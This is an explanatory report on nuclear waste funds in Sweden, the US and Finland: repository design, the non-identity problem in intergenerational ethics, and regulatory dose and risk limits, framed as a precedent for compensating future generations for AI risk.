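# Nuclear waste funds as a precedent for compensating future generations for AI risk

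## What nuclear waste funds are and whom they serve

A nuclear waste fund is a pool of money that nuclear power companies pay into while their reactors run, to cover the cost of disposing of the waste decades later. The most dangerous waste is spent fuel, the uranium fuel that operators remove from a reactor once it no longer works well. It needs isolation for at least 100,000 years, and no company or state has lasted a tenth as long. Governments that allowed nuclear power therefore had to decide what they owed to people who would live with the waste and never use the electricity. Sweden, the United States and Finland each set up a fund, with very different results.

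The people who develop AI collect the gains now, while part of the danger may fall on people who are not yet born and have no say. Nuclear waste creates a similar imbalance, and it is one of the few cases in which governments have acted on such an obligation to future people, through fees, legal limits and money set aside.

### Why spent fuel stays dangerous

Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) explains that spent nuclear fuel still holds most of its original uranium, but also plutonium and fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. The spent fuel could give a lethal dose to a person nearby, according to Engineers Ireland's *Finland lines up plan to bury spent nuclear fuel for 100,000 years*. A dose is the amount of radiation a body receives, adjusted for how much damage that kind of radiation does. Doses are measured in millisieverts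 (mSv), each equal to 100 of the American unit, the millirem. Regulators can compare an extra dose with the dose everyone gets each year from natural sources.

The radioactivity of spent fuel falls fast at first and then very slowly. According to *The journey from radioactive to stable*, a page by SKB, the company that handles waste for Sweden's reactor owners, it drops by 90 percent in the first week after shutdown. It drops by 90 percent of what remains during a year or so in a pool at the plant, and the next 90 percent drop takes 40 years. From about the thousandth year on, a 90 percent drop takes almost 30,000 years.

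The decline in radioactivity slows because spent fuel is a mixture, and each radioactive substance in it has its own half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. After three centuries, about a thousandth of a substance with a 30-year half-life is left, compared with more than 99 percent of one with a 30,000-year half-life. The short-lived substances decay first, so the radioactivity that remains comes mostly from the long-lived ones.

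The kind of danger changes too. After 1,000 years almost all the direct radiation has gone, and what remains does its harm when someone eats it or breathes it in. So the main worry for people in the far future is that buried material gets into their water and food. The usual figure of 100,000 years marks the point at which the fuel is about as radioactive as the ore mined to make it. That is a sensible benchmark, but the fuel is not harmless by then, and Swedish rules require repository planners to assess safety over a million years.

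### How a repository isolates it

A repository is a set of tunnels hundreds of metres down in rock, where an operator permanently seals spent fuel. Sweden and Finland have chosen nearly the same design, with barriers of copper, clay and bedrock between the fuel and the surface.

SKB's *Our methodology* describes the Swedish version. Workers load the fuel into a canister about five metres long, with a copper shell five centimetres thick around a metal insert. A full canister weighs about 25 tons. It goes into a hole in the rock about 500 metres down, and bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, fills the space around it.

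As long as the copper stays tight, nothing gets out. The insert gives the canister strength, and the copper resists corrosion. Once the clay has swollen, water barely moves through it, so corrosive substances in the groundwater reach the copper very slowly. The clay also has to cushion the canister if the rock shifts. According to Birgersson (2016), *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark*, clay with a density below 1,800 kilograms per cubic metre may let microbes thrive early on, and clay above 2,050 is too stiff to absorb a rock movement, so the design aims for 1,950 to 2,050. The canister should then survive a slip of up to five centimetres. If a canister leaks anyway, the clay and the rock slow the release, because radioactive material sticks to minerals in the cracks on its way up.

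Two of the design principles Birgersson sets out affect what one generation leaves to another. The barriers must work without maintenance or any supply of energy or material. The site should also hold nothing worth mining, so that people who have forgotten the repository have little reason to drill there. If both conditions hold, later generations need to do nothing. This also makes the funding manageable, because the fund has to last only until the tunnels are closed, not for 100,000 years.

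It is debatable whether they will hold. *SOU 2010:6* (2010), a Swedish official report, reported that new research had cast doubt on how long copper lasts even in pure, oxygen-free water. In AFP's *In Finland, radioactive spent nuclear fuel soon to be buried underground* (2026), an expert at the Finnish regulator names corrosion and earthquakes during future ice ages as the main long-term risks. The head of a Finnish conservation group objects in the same article that nobody can guarantee safety for thousands of years.

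The operator of a nuclear waste repository submits a safety case, which is a documented argument, with models and tests, that the repository will meet its safety limits. No operator guarantees that it will. The Finnish waste company Posiva argued in its *Interim Summary Safety Case* (2010) that the fuel would stay isolated for hundreds of thousands of years, except in a few unlikely circumstances affecting a small number of canisters. A regulator can test a claim like that piece by piece, which it could not do with a guarantee.

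### Three countries

Sweden has twelve reactors, six of them still running. Their owners pay a fee for every kilowatt-hour they sell into a state-run Nuclear Waste Fund, which held about SEK 83 billion at the end of 2024, according to SKB's *Funding*. The fund pays for dismantling the plants and handling all their waste. The largest cost is a repository at Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm, for about 5,600 canisters of spent fuel, according to *Kärnavfallsavgifter och säkerhetsbelopp* (2026), a report by the Swedish National Debt Office (Riksgälden), which has supervised the financing since 2018. No spent fuel has been placed in the repository yet, and it is currently stored in pools at a central facility in Oskarshamn.

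In the United States, the federal government took responsibility for disposing of spent fuel. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to start collecting it from power plants by 31 January 1998, and customers of nuclear utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for this. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026) reproduces a congressional committee's account of what followed. The government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the disposal site, applied for a licence in 2008 and dropped the project in 2010, a decision the committee attributes to policy rather than engineering. In 2013 a court ruled that the government could not keep charging for disposal it no longer had a plan to provide, and the fee ended in May 2014. The fund holds about $51 billion, and more than 99,000 tons of spent fuel remain at 75 sites in 33 states.

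Finland is the furthest along. Posiva, owned by the nuclear operators TVO and Fortum, began work in 2004 on a repository called Onkalo on the island of Olkiluoto. On 22 October 2026 the government granted it the first operating licence anywhere for a spent fuel repository. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva cannot start until the regulator has made a final inspection, and that the company has given no start date. Disposal is expected to continue into the 2120s. Posiva will then close the tunnels, and the state will become responsible for the fuel.

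How much money a fund must collect now for work decades away depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future sum is reduced to give its value today. A cost C due in t years has a value today of C / (1 + r)^t, where r is the rate. A bill of SEK 1,000 due in fifty years requires SEK 372 today at 2 percent a year, but only SEK 228 at 3 percent, so a small change in the rate can change the fee substantially. In the Swedish system, the rate should match the return that the fund expects on its investments, which makes it a financial forecast. It has no bearing on the moral question of whether an injury in fifty years matters less than an injury now.

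Swedish reactor owners also provide collateral in the form of guarantees, which the fund can call on if an operator stops paying or if costs exceed the money set aside. In practice, these guarantees come from the operators' parent companies.

### Four things a generation can do for later ones

"Paying our debt to the future" can mean several different things. A generation can spend money now to prevent harm to later people. It can pay for the work in advance, so that later generations don't have to. It can compensate people with a payment or benefit because they were harmed or exposed to a risk. Or it can pass on information and choices, and let later people judge for themselves.

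Funding waste disposal, preventing harm and compensating victims can each happen without the others. The United States has funded much of the work, with $51 billion set aside, but it has no repository and so has prevented no long-term harm. A country could also build an excellent repository with borrowed money, which would protect its descendants but leave them in debt. Compensation requires neither a repository nor a fund set up in advance, but it does require an identifiable victim and a payer who still exists, and both are hard to secure across thousands of years. It also faces the non-identity problem, which is that a policy that changes who is born seems to harm none of the people born because of it.

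Information costs the least of the four to provide and is perhaps the hardest to preserve. Posiva's licence requires it to keep the essential data about the fuel so that the state can have it after closure. ScienceBlog's *Sweden's 100,000-Year Nuclear Puzzle* reports that researchers at Linköping University have developed a strategy to warn people about Forsmark for up to 100,000 years.

Many national programmes have discussed preserving later people's choices through retrievability, the option to take the fuel back out, whether because they have found a use for it or because they no longer trust the copper canisters. This conflicts with the passive design. The fuel is easy to retrieve while the tunnels stay open, but someone has to guard and drain them, and pay for it. Closing the tunnels ends that work but makes retrieval expensive.

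### Whom the money serves

Of these four, the funds do one directly, which is to pay for the work. *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?*, by the Swedish National Debt Office (Riksgälden), gives the purpose of securing the money as "ultimately to protect future taxpayers". Riksgälden's 2026 report says the law aims to make those who generated the waste bear the cost of disposal, so that the state pays for neither the dismantling nor the repository. The American fee rested on a similar principle, that people who benefit from nuclear electricity should cover the cost of its waste.

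The list of who gets the money bears this out. In 2024 the Swedish fund paid out SEK 4.1 billion, which the Swedish National Debt Office breaks down by recipient:

| Recipient of Swedish fund money, 2024 | SEK million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SKB, the waste company | 1,859.6 | 45% |
| Reactor companies (Barsebäck, Oskarshamn, Ringhals) | 2,017.1 | 49% |
| Other companies with nuclear waste | 230.8 | 6% |
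| Two municipalities and a county board | 4.8 | 0.1% |

The municipalities are Östhammar, where the repository is to go, and Oskarshamn, where the fuel is now. They are the only recipients that represent people living near the waste, and they receive about a thousandth of the money. None is set aside for people whom a leak might injure. American spending is similar. Of the $11.5 billion spent so far, the Department of Energy records $7.5 billion for the first repository, mostly Yucca Mountain, and nearly all the rest for other parts of the waste programme.

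SKB's cost estimate for the Swedish programme runs into the 2090s, when the last work should be finished. The system therefore protects people who will be paying taxes over the next seventy years or so, many of them already born. Someone who drinks from a contaminated well near Forsmark in 40,000 years is outside the period the fund covers.

The funds help protect people in the distant future by paying for the copper and clay that isolate the waste. Preventing those people from being poisoned is worth more than compensating them afterwards, and it is probably the only thing of value that anyone can deliver across so much time. But their protection then depends entirely on the safety case being right. If it is wrong, the Swedish fund holds no reserve for the injured, and any compensation would have to come from elsewhere.

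Nuclear waste funds do not fully protect even taxpayers. The Government of Sweden's *New nuclear power is an investment in society* (2026) describes a proposal under which the state could cover part of the fixed costs of a waste system for new reactors, about SEK 122 billion in all, so that the first company to build does not risk bearing them alone. American taxpayers are already paying. When the Department of Energy missed its 1998 deadline to collect spent fuel, utilities sued for the cost of storing it, and the courts held that the Treasury must pay the damages. By the committee's count in Hill Heat, utilities have received $12.2 billion.

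## Deciding what is owed to people not yet born

If a government wanted to set aside money for a woman who drinks from a contaminated well near Forsmark in 40,000 years, it would first have to explain why the people who used the nuclear electricity owe her anything. That is hard, because she would probably never have existed if Sweden had not used nuclear power.

Philosophers have argued about this non-identity problem since around 1980, and nuclear waste was one of their early examples. *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management* (1983), a chapter in a collection on energy policy, describes waste disposal as "a paradigm of an intergenerational moral problem". *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit in the same collection, compares two imaginary leaks.

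### A lazy technician and a cheap energy policy

In the first case a technician can't be bothered to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician did his job, so a check would have spared the victims. The simple objection to his laziness is that it left them worse off. He is to blame even though none of them existed at the time, just as someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

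In the second case, which Parfit calls the Risky Policy, a community chooses between two energy policies. Both are safe for centuries, but one carries risks after that. The riskier policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime, and the community chooses it. In the fuller version, in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the community buries its waste where no earthquake is likely for the next few centuries. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which has no effect on them until it kills them at about the age of 40.

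Parfit argues that the choice was not worse for any of these people:

1. Who a person is depends on when her parents conceived her. A month earlier or later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child.
2. A policy that changes living standards changes the details of daily life, including whom people marry and when they conceive. The British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, and Parfit thinks this alone affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.
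3. These changes spread, because different children grow up to have different children of their own. After about three centuries, nobody in the community would have been born under both policies.
4. The victims' lives are worth living, even though they end at 40.
5. So no victim is worse off than she would have been under the safe policy. Under the safe policy she would not have existed.

The fourth step is a stipulation, which is reasonable for a disease without symptoms. People tend to doubt the third step. In reply, Parfit asks how many people now alive could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

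Some philosophers conclude that the community did nothing wrong. Parfit rejects the assumption behind this conclusion, which he calls "Wrongs Require Victims". He was sure that there is some objection to the Risky Policy, and was inclined to think it as strong as the objection to the technician. In support, he describes two medical programmes, of which a government can afford only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that gives the child a handicap, and cure it. The second would test women before pregnancy for a condition that causes the same handicap but always passes within two months, and advise those who have it to wait before conceiving. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer handicapped children a year, but only the first would make particular children better off, since the second would lead to different children being born. Parfit judged the programmes equally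 worthwhile, and he knew more people who agreed than who didn't. Michael Otsuka disagrees, arguing that it makes a moral difference whether someone is worse off than she could have been.

If no victim has a complaint, the objection to the Risky Policy needs another basis. Parfit found one by comparing two possible populations of the same size. His principle Q holds that it is bad if the people who do live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. Q counts against the Risky Policy because the people living under the safe policy would not have died at 40 from radiation. But Q applies only when the numbers are equal, and an energy policy will almost always change the size of a population. Parfit wanted a wider principle, which he called Theory X, but he never completed it.

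### What this does to a claim for compensation

Compensation usually makes up the difference between how the victim fared and how they would have fared without the wrong. This is simple enough in principle for the technician's victims. But someone who dies at 40 because of the Risky Policy would never have existed without it, so she has no better life of her own to compare with. A lawyer defending the community could say that it owes her nothing. If bringing a person into existence counts as a benefit, the lawyer could even argue that the policy left her better off.

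Courts have faced this puzzle on a smaller scale in "wrongful life" claims, in which a child born with a serious genetic disorder sues the medical staff who failed to advise the parents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts reject these claims, finding that the child has lost nothing because the parents would have had a different child if they had been properly advised. Philosophers have the same worry about reparations to the descendants of enslaved people. Andrew Cohen asked how anyone can claim compensation for "a wrong that was a condition of her existence". Kamm's *Baselines and Compensation* describes a wider family of tort cases in which a wrongful act leaves the victim no worse off, because the same injury would have happened anyway, or even better off. Crespi's *Would it be Unethical to Dump Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*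 applies the identity argument directly to nuclear waste.

The philosophers David Heyd and David Boonin accept that choices like the Risky Policy are not wrong as long as the victims' lives are worth living. Boonin thinks people recoil from this only because someone who is badly off in ordinary life has usually lost something, and they wrongly assume the same of these victims. That could explain a first reaction, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why philosophers who have spent forty years considering the difference between being badly off and having lost something still think the choice is wrong.

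The argument puts in doubt only the victims' special claim on the people who buried the waste. Once the leak has happened, the victims exist, and paying for their treatment makes them better off in the ordinary sense. The woman near Forsmark has the same claim to help as anyone else who is equally ill. But a compensation fund depends on her special claim, because that claim is the reason to reserve money for her ahead of other sick people.

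### A right that the victims might waive

In 1986, James Woodward proposed restoring the special claim by arguing that one person can violate another's right without making her worse off. In his example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline seat because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent's refusal saved Smith's life, but it still wronged him. If Woodward is right, the people who die at 40 have a right not to be killed by others' buried waste, and the community violated it.

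The ticket agent case is a less useful comparison than it seems, because the agent did not know that the plane would crash. In a similar case from Parfit, a careless driver causes someone to lose a leg, and the injury later keeps the victim out of a war that would have killed him. The driver is still to blame, because he could foresee only harm. But a community that chooses the Risky Policy and understands the identity argument knows in advance that no victim will be worse off. If the agent had known about the crash and turned Smith away purely out of racism, most people would still say that he wronged Smith, but it is much harder to say what he would owe Smith beyond an apology.

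Parfit had addressed the appeal to rights two years before Woodward's article. He described a middle-aged man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. If told that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could have answered that he waived the right. Parfit thinks that the victims of the Risky Policy might do the same. They would be sorry to die young, but they would not regret a policy without which they would never have lived. In *Comments*, published in the same volume of *Ethics* as Woodward's article, Parfit (1986) still held that rights cannot supply the whole objection.

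A possible waiver is a weak defence for the community. Parfit concedes that he can't assume every victim would waive the right, and the objection still holds if even one of thousands refuses. David Velleman argues that being glad to exist does not amount to giving up a birthright. Victims could also waive blame without waiving help. A woman of 35 who knows she has five years left might bear no grudge against the people who buried the waste and still think their fund should pay for her care.

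A more serious problem is that the appeal to rights seems to condemn too much. Parfit imagines Jane, who has an inherited disease that will kill her painlessly at about 40 and will do the same to any child she has. If it is wrong to create someone whose right to a full life nobody can fulfil, Jane acts wrongly by having a child, which few people would accept. Ruth has a similar disease, but hers kills only males, and she could pay for a technique that would guarantee her a daughter. She saves the money and has a son. The objection to Ruth is clearly stronger, and the only difference is that she had a safer alternative. A community with a safe energy policy available is in Ruth's position. For real waste programmes, this shifts the focus from the victims' rights to the cost of doing better. A country resembles Ruth if it leaves spent fuel in a shallow trench when its reactor owners could afford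 to bury it in copper and clay under 500 metres of rock.

Another version of the rights argument fits waste funds fairly well. Some philosophers argue that the wrong is exploitation, in which earlier people treat later people unfairly by keeping the gains and passing on the danger. A waiver doesn't remove that unfairness, and Jane exploits nobody. The beneficiary-pays principle behind the Swedish and American fees is closely related to this argument. But if people in 10,000 years are far richer and healthier than people now, it is hard to describe a small risk from Forsmark as exploitation.

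### Harm without a comparison

Another reply is to define harm without comparing what happened to what would have happened otherwise. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) uses a radioactive waste policy as an example. On her view, an action harms a person if it causes her pain, disease, disability or death. On this definition, the community has harmed the people who die at 40. Seana Shiffrin makes a similar point with a gold bar that someone drops on you as a gift. It injures you even if the gold is worth far more than the injury costs you.

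Non-comparative harm is enough to justify blame, but it leaves open whether benefits can offset the harm when compensation is decided. A surgeon who saves a patient's sight but leaves a scar on her face has harmed her by this definition, yet nobody thinks he owes her money for the scar. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, McMahan thinks that non-comparative harm explains why it is wrong to create a miserable person. But he recognizes that if existence can be bad for someone without being worse for her, a good life ought to count as good for her in the same way. The community could then argue that the victim's forty good years offset her early death, just as the patient's sight offsets her scar.

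One possible answer is that the surgeon could not have saved the patient's sight without the scar, whereas the community could have given somebody a full life without the radiation, although it would have been a different person. This answer relies on Q, which compares populations and gives no individual a claim. Another method is to measure the victim's loss from a fixed standard, such as a normal lifespan in her own time. This gives a sum that someone could pay, but it assumes that everyone should reach at least that standard, which is a separate moral claim that needs its own defence.

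### Careless burial and the people it hurts

A country with nuclear power decides to build reactors and later decides how carefully to handle their spent fuel. Building reactors changes prices, jobs and whole towns, so it certainly changes who is born. Handling the fuel seems less likely to do so. If the same people would be born whether the fuel is buried carefully or carelessly, anyone hurt by careless burial has an ordinary claim, and the non-identity problem affects only the decision to build. This would suit waste funds, because they deal with fuel that already exists.

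An operator could answer that the two decisions, taken as a package, hurt nobody. In *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, Tomlin (2022) studies cases in which each act makes someone worse off but the acts together do not. The package argument isn't very persuasive here. A surgeon who restores a patient's sight and then steals her watch still has to give it back, because the theft was a separate choice. Similarly, a country that has built its reactors can still choose good copper for its waste canisters.

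Whether burial really leaves identities unchanged is a harder question, and the answer depends on how long one waits. University of Maryland lecture notes on Parfit's example work with about 2,000 couples on whom the existence of one person depends over 300 years. If a policy slightly alters when one couple in 2,000 conceives, the notes conclude, almost everyone alive in 300 years would be a different person. That is a little too strong. If the altered couples are scattered at random, the chance that a given person descends from none of them is

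(1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.37,

so about 63 percent would be different people. But the number of ancestral couples roughly doubles with each generation. Another century multiplies it by more than ten, and the chance of descending from none of the altered couples falls below one in 10,000.

A cheap, careless programme for burying Sweden's spent fuel would employ fewer people than a careful one, and in different places, so some of them would meet different partners. That could easily alter one couple in several thousand near the sites. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and a family tree that deep has far more places than there have ever been people. The same couples must fill many of those places, so any couple whose line survives probably ends up as an ancestor of nearly everyone in the region. The same reasoning applies to the technician's tank if the leak comes late enough. A technician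 who stays to check the tank gets home later that evening and may conceive a different child, and that one change could be enough to alter who is living in the region by the time of a leak.

So the distinction between building reactors and handling waste protects people for perhaps a century or two. After that, careless burial is, strictly speaking, no more "worse for" its victims than the Risky Policy was. But this result should make us suspicious of the "worse for" test. The technician is equally negligent whether the tank leaks after 200 years or after 10,000, and it would be very odd if he were guilty in the first case and innocent in the second because getting home on time one evening changed who was later born.

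According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply by questioning whether the wrong choice makes the victim's existence any more probable than the right one would have. Before the burial, the chance that a particular person will be born in 10,000 years is almost nil, and it has the same value, p, whether the waste is buried carefully or carelessly. Suppose that, if she is born, she would live to 80 with careful burial, while careless burial would give her a 10 percent chance of dying at 40 instead. Her expected years of life are then 80p with careful burial and 76p with careless burial. Careless burial therefore lowers every possible person's prospects without improving anyone's chance of being born.

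This is probably the best of the replies for decisions about existing waste, since regulators have to decide in advance and can only consider prospects. It helps a compensation claim less, because the claimant already exists and is asking about what actually happened. If a court asks what would have happened otherwise, the answer is still that she would not have existed. She could avoid this problem by accusing the authorities of her own time if they knew about the leak and failed to warn her, since they would have harmed a person who was already alive. Unfortunately, those authorities, like her, never used the electricity that produced the waste.

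### What governments have promised

Official documents on nuclear waste do not mention any of this, and they don't need to, because the duties they set out do not depend on who the future people are. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets international nuclear standards, published *Principles of Radioactive Waste Management* in 1995. Under its fourth principle, predicted effects on the health of future generations must not exceed "relevant levels of impact that are acceptable today". Under its fifth, the waste must not impose "undue burdens on future generations". Neither requires anyone to know how a particular person would have fared under another policy. A regulator predicts the exposure of whoever is living near the repository and compares it with a limit.

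The 1995 text was guidance, but a treaty followed. Negotiators adopted the IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* on 5 September 1997, and it came into force on 18 June 2001. Its first article commits member states to protecting people from radiation "now and in the future", and to meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs and aspirations". Under its fourth article, states must strive to avoid predictable impacts on future generations greater than those they permit for the current one. This requires only an effort, but it makes the same comparison between generations as the 1995 text. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles*, which later replaced the 1995 document, keeps the commitment to people "present and future".

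In 1995 the waste committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an organisation of mostly rich countries with nuclear expertise, published a collective opinion called *The Environmental and Ethical Basis of Geological Disposal*. It concluded that today's generation meets its responsibilities better through final disposal than through stores that need surveillance and "may in due course be neglected by future societies". It also found no ethical basis for discounting future damage to health. *Deciding for the Future* (1997), written by the National Academy of Public Administration for the US Department of Energy, described every generation as a "trustee" for those that follow, and held that no generation should deprive later ones of a quality of life comparable to its own.

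All of these texts use "future generations" to mean whoever will be alive. Parfit illustrates the ambiguity in such wording with a general who always makes his the winning side, either by commanding brilliantly or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, "making future people safer" can mean protecting particular people or arranging for safer people to exist instead. The official promises are true only in the second sense. Parfit believed that this distinction makes no moral difference, and in 1983 he thought that people who agreed could use the usual wording as convenient shorthand. He also admitted that he would be tempted to suppress the identity argument among people who disagreed, for fear that they would stop caring about the distant future. Tim Mulgan has since suggested that a society might do best to teach its members two mistaken beliefs, that future people are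 a fixed group and that every wrong has a victim, because the two mistakes roughly cancel out.

Under this wording, no particular person holds the right. A state that buries its fuel badly breaks its duty, and other states can complain at treaty meetings, but a farmer in the year 12,000 could not show that the breach had harmed her. The wording still works for preventing harm and for collecting money from the people who use the electricity, because neither needs a claimant. The two 1995 principles contain nothing about paying anyone who falls ill.

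### People who cannot agree to the risk

Kristin Shrader-Frechette, an American philosopher of science, raised a different objection to permanent disposal in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). She argued that people may normally impose a serious risk on others only with their free and informed consent. Those who will live above a repository in 5,000 years can't give it, and nobody now has good grounds for presuming it, especially since geologists are uncertain how the rock will behave over such periods. Sealing the repository also permanently takes the decision away from later generations. She preferred monitored storage from which they can retrieve the waste.

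Parfit also thinks that the absence of consent cannot be the objection to the Risky Policy. Failing to ask is wrong only when asking is possible, and nobody can ask the unborn. When asking is impossible, he would have us consider whether the people affected would later regret what we did. The victims of the Risky Policy would not, since they owe their lives to it. This test is too permissive, because it would let a community do almost anything to its distant descendants, provided that it also changed who they were and left their lives barely worth living.

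A more practical answer to Shrader-Frechette is that the waste already exists, so every way of dealing with it imposes something on people who have not agreed. Storage in pools or casks commits them to guarding it and paying for the guards, and exposes them to radiation if a war or an economic collapse ends the guarding. The Nuclear Energy Agency's committee relied on this point when it advised against assuming a stable society for the indefinite future. Since later people have consented to neither storage nor burial, their lack of consent is no reason to choose one over the other. Her argument still supports giving them as much of the decision as is compatible with their safety. That favours keeping the tunnels open for some decades, keeping good records, and keeping retrieval possible, even if expensive. Her argument is also stronger against creating new waste than against burying the old,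 since a country can still decide against a new reactor.

### When the generations want different things

Much of the work of Behnam Taebi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes between future generations, which this report has so far treated as one group with one interest. *To Recycle or Not to Recycle?* (2008), by Taebi and the reactor physicist Jan Leen Kloosterman, compares two ways of dealing with spent fuel. A country can bury it directly, or it can reprocess it first, separating out the uranium and plutonium for new fuel. Direct burial leaves waste that they treat as dangerous for about 200,000 years. Reprocessing cuts that to roughly 10,000, but it exposes workers and neighbours to more radiation now and produces separated plutonium, which someone could steal for a weapon.

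Reprocessing therefore lowers the risk to people in the year 50,000 but raises it for people alive today, and direct burial does the opposite. Taebi and Kloosterman ask supporters of direct burial to explain why distant people should bear the risk for so long, and supporters of reprocessing to show that accepting more danger now really reduces it later. Sealing a repository raises a similar conflict, because open tunnels benefit the next few generations and closed ones benefit people much later.

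The American panel's *Deciding for the Future* addressed such conflicts by giving priority to the living and the generations that come soon after them, and by putting "near-term concrete hazards" ahead of "long-term hypothetical hazards". There are decent reasons for this, since near-term dangers are easier to predict and prevent. The non-identity problem adds a bad reason. Only the next few generations contain people who would exist whatever we do, so if complaints count only when they come from people left worse off than they would otherwise have been, the near future always takes priority. Anyone who rejects that result, as most of these documents apparently do, has to base what we owe distant people on how well they fare.

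The IAEA's fourth principle limits the risk to future generations to the level people accept today, which resolves part of Taebi's conflict. If direct burial keeps the people of the year 50,000 within that limit, it is hard to ask plant workers now to take on extra radiation to lower the risk further. If direct burial can't do that, the present generation has to accept more risk or more expense itself. The remaining dispute is about how high the acceptable level is, and whether anyone can show that a repository will stay below it for so long.

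## Setting a safety limit for people in the distant future

A safety rule for a repository must specify whom it protects, how much radiation or risk those people may be exposed to, and for how many years the operator must show that the limit holds. Finland, Sweden and the United States have each set these terms in law. They follow much the same principle, that future people deserve the same protection as people today, but they chose quite different numbers.

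### The person the limit protects

Regulators cannot check the dose of everyone who will ever live near a repository, so they imagine a person who would be exposed to more radiation than almost anyone else, and assume that if she is safe, the others are too.

In Finland, the hypothetical person whom the limit protects belongs to a self-sustaining family or small village next to the disposal site. In *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018), the Finnish radiation regulator, STUK, has repository operators assume that the village has a small lake and a shallow well. The villagers drink the water, irrigate their crops with it and give it to their animals, so any radioactive material that reaches the surface could enter their bodies in several ways. The operator calculates the average dose in this group.

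The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its safety limit for Yucca Mountain to protect an imaginary person who lives in the desert south of the mountain, above the most contaminated part of the groundwater. This person eats like the present residents of Amargosa Valley, the nearest town, and drinks two litres of well water a day. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority protects a representative member of whichever group faces the greatest risk.

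All three regulators assume that people will go on living roughly as they do now. A Finnish operator has to model changes in ground and sea level, but may keep human habits, diets and metabolism as they are today. The EPA forbids the Department of Energy to predict changes in society, human biology or technology. This assumption seems naive for a period longer than recorded history, but without it an operator could excuse almost any leak by assuming that people in 20,000 years will filter their water or cure cancer.

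The Finnish guide treats accidental drilling into the repository as a separate case. Operators assume that this could happen from 200 years after closure, when nobody remembers what is down there. They estimate the dose where they can, and the chance of a dose high enough to cause radiation sickness or burns must be very low. No fixed dose limit applies, because no repository design could keep a driller safe after the drill has gone through a canister.

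### The limits as cancer risks

Finland limits the yearly dose to 0.1 mSv. The government sets this limit in the Nuclear Energy Decree, and the regulator, STUK, sets the rules for showing compliance in its *Regulation on the Safety of Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018). Sweden's regulation, SSMFS 2008:37, instead limits the yearly risk of harm to the representative person to one in a million. At Yucca Mountain the dose limit is 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years after closure, then 1 mSv a year up to a million years.

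To compare these, one has to convert doses into risks. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, the expert body whose advice most countries follow, estimates that radiation adds a cancer risk of about 5.5 percent per sievert (1,000 mSv), averaged over a population of all ages. The risk from one year's exposure is therefore

risk = dose in sieverts × 0.055.

For the Finnish limit, this gives 0.0001 × 0.055 = 0.0000055, or 5.5 in a million. The cancer would usually appear decades after exposure. The last column of the table shows the total risk for someone who receives the maximum dose every year for 70 years.

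| Rule | Yearly limit | Added cancer risk per year | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | risk of 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 |
| Finland, first several thousand years | 0.1 mSv | 5.5 in a million | 1 in 2,600 |
| United States, first 10,000 years | 0.15 mSv | about 8 in a million | 1 in 1,700 |
| United States, 10,000 to 1 million years | 1 mSv | 55 in a million | 1 in 260 |

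Natural radiation from rock, air, food and space gives the average person a dose of about 2.4 mSv a year, which by the same formula is a risk of 132 in a million. Even the loosest limit in the table allows an additional dose less than half as large.

The formula assumes risk is proportional to dose, so a tenth of the dose brings a tenth of the risk. Researchers can measure extra cancers reliably only at doses of roughly 100 mSv and above. Below that they extrapolate, and some scientists think very small doses do less harm than this assumption implies, or none. If they are right, the true risks are lower than the table shows in every row.

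By these figures Sweden is more than five times as strict as Finland, but only when a fairly large number of people share the exposure. The Swedish authority's guidance applies the one-in-a-million limit in such cases, for example when a leak reaches a lake that supplies a town. If only a few people are exposed, as with a single drilled well, it accepts a risk of up to ten in a million. That is about 0.14 mSv a year using the authority's own conversion factor of 7.3 percent per sievert, an older figure that also counts hereditary effects. A family with a contaminated well could thus legally receive a slightly higher dose in Sweden than in Finland.

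Finland makes a similar distinction, but its main limit of 0.1 mSv applies to the small group, a family or village. Larger groups living around a big lake or along the coast may receive only between 1 and 10 percent of that. The upper end, 0.01 mSv, corresponds to a risk of 0.7 in a million by the Swedish factor, close to the Swedish limit. Both countries accept a higher risk for each person in a small group than in a large one, though this isn't clear from their main limits alone.

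The difference between limiting dose and limiting risk is more important, because a risk limit takes account of how likely the exposure is. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a canister fails in a way that gives the villagers 0.2 mSv a year. The Swedish calculation is 0.05 × 0.0002 × 0.073, or 0.7 in a million, so the repository passes. In Finland the dose limit applies to the "expected evolution" of the repository, which STUK defines to include cases where one or more barriers work less well than planned. If STUK counted this failure among them, the repository would fail, because 0.2 mSv is twice the limit. A leak that was certain to give a whole town 0.005 mSv would pass in both countries, and one that gave it 0.05 mSv would fail in both.

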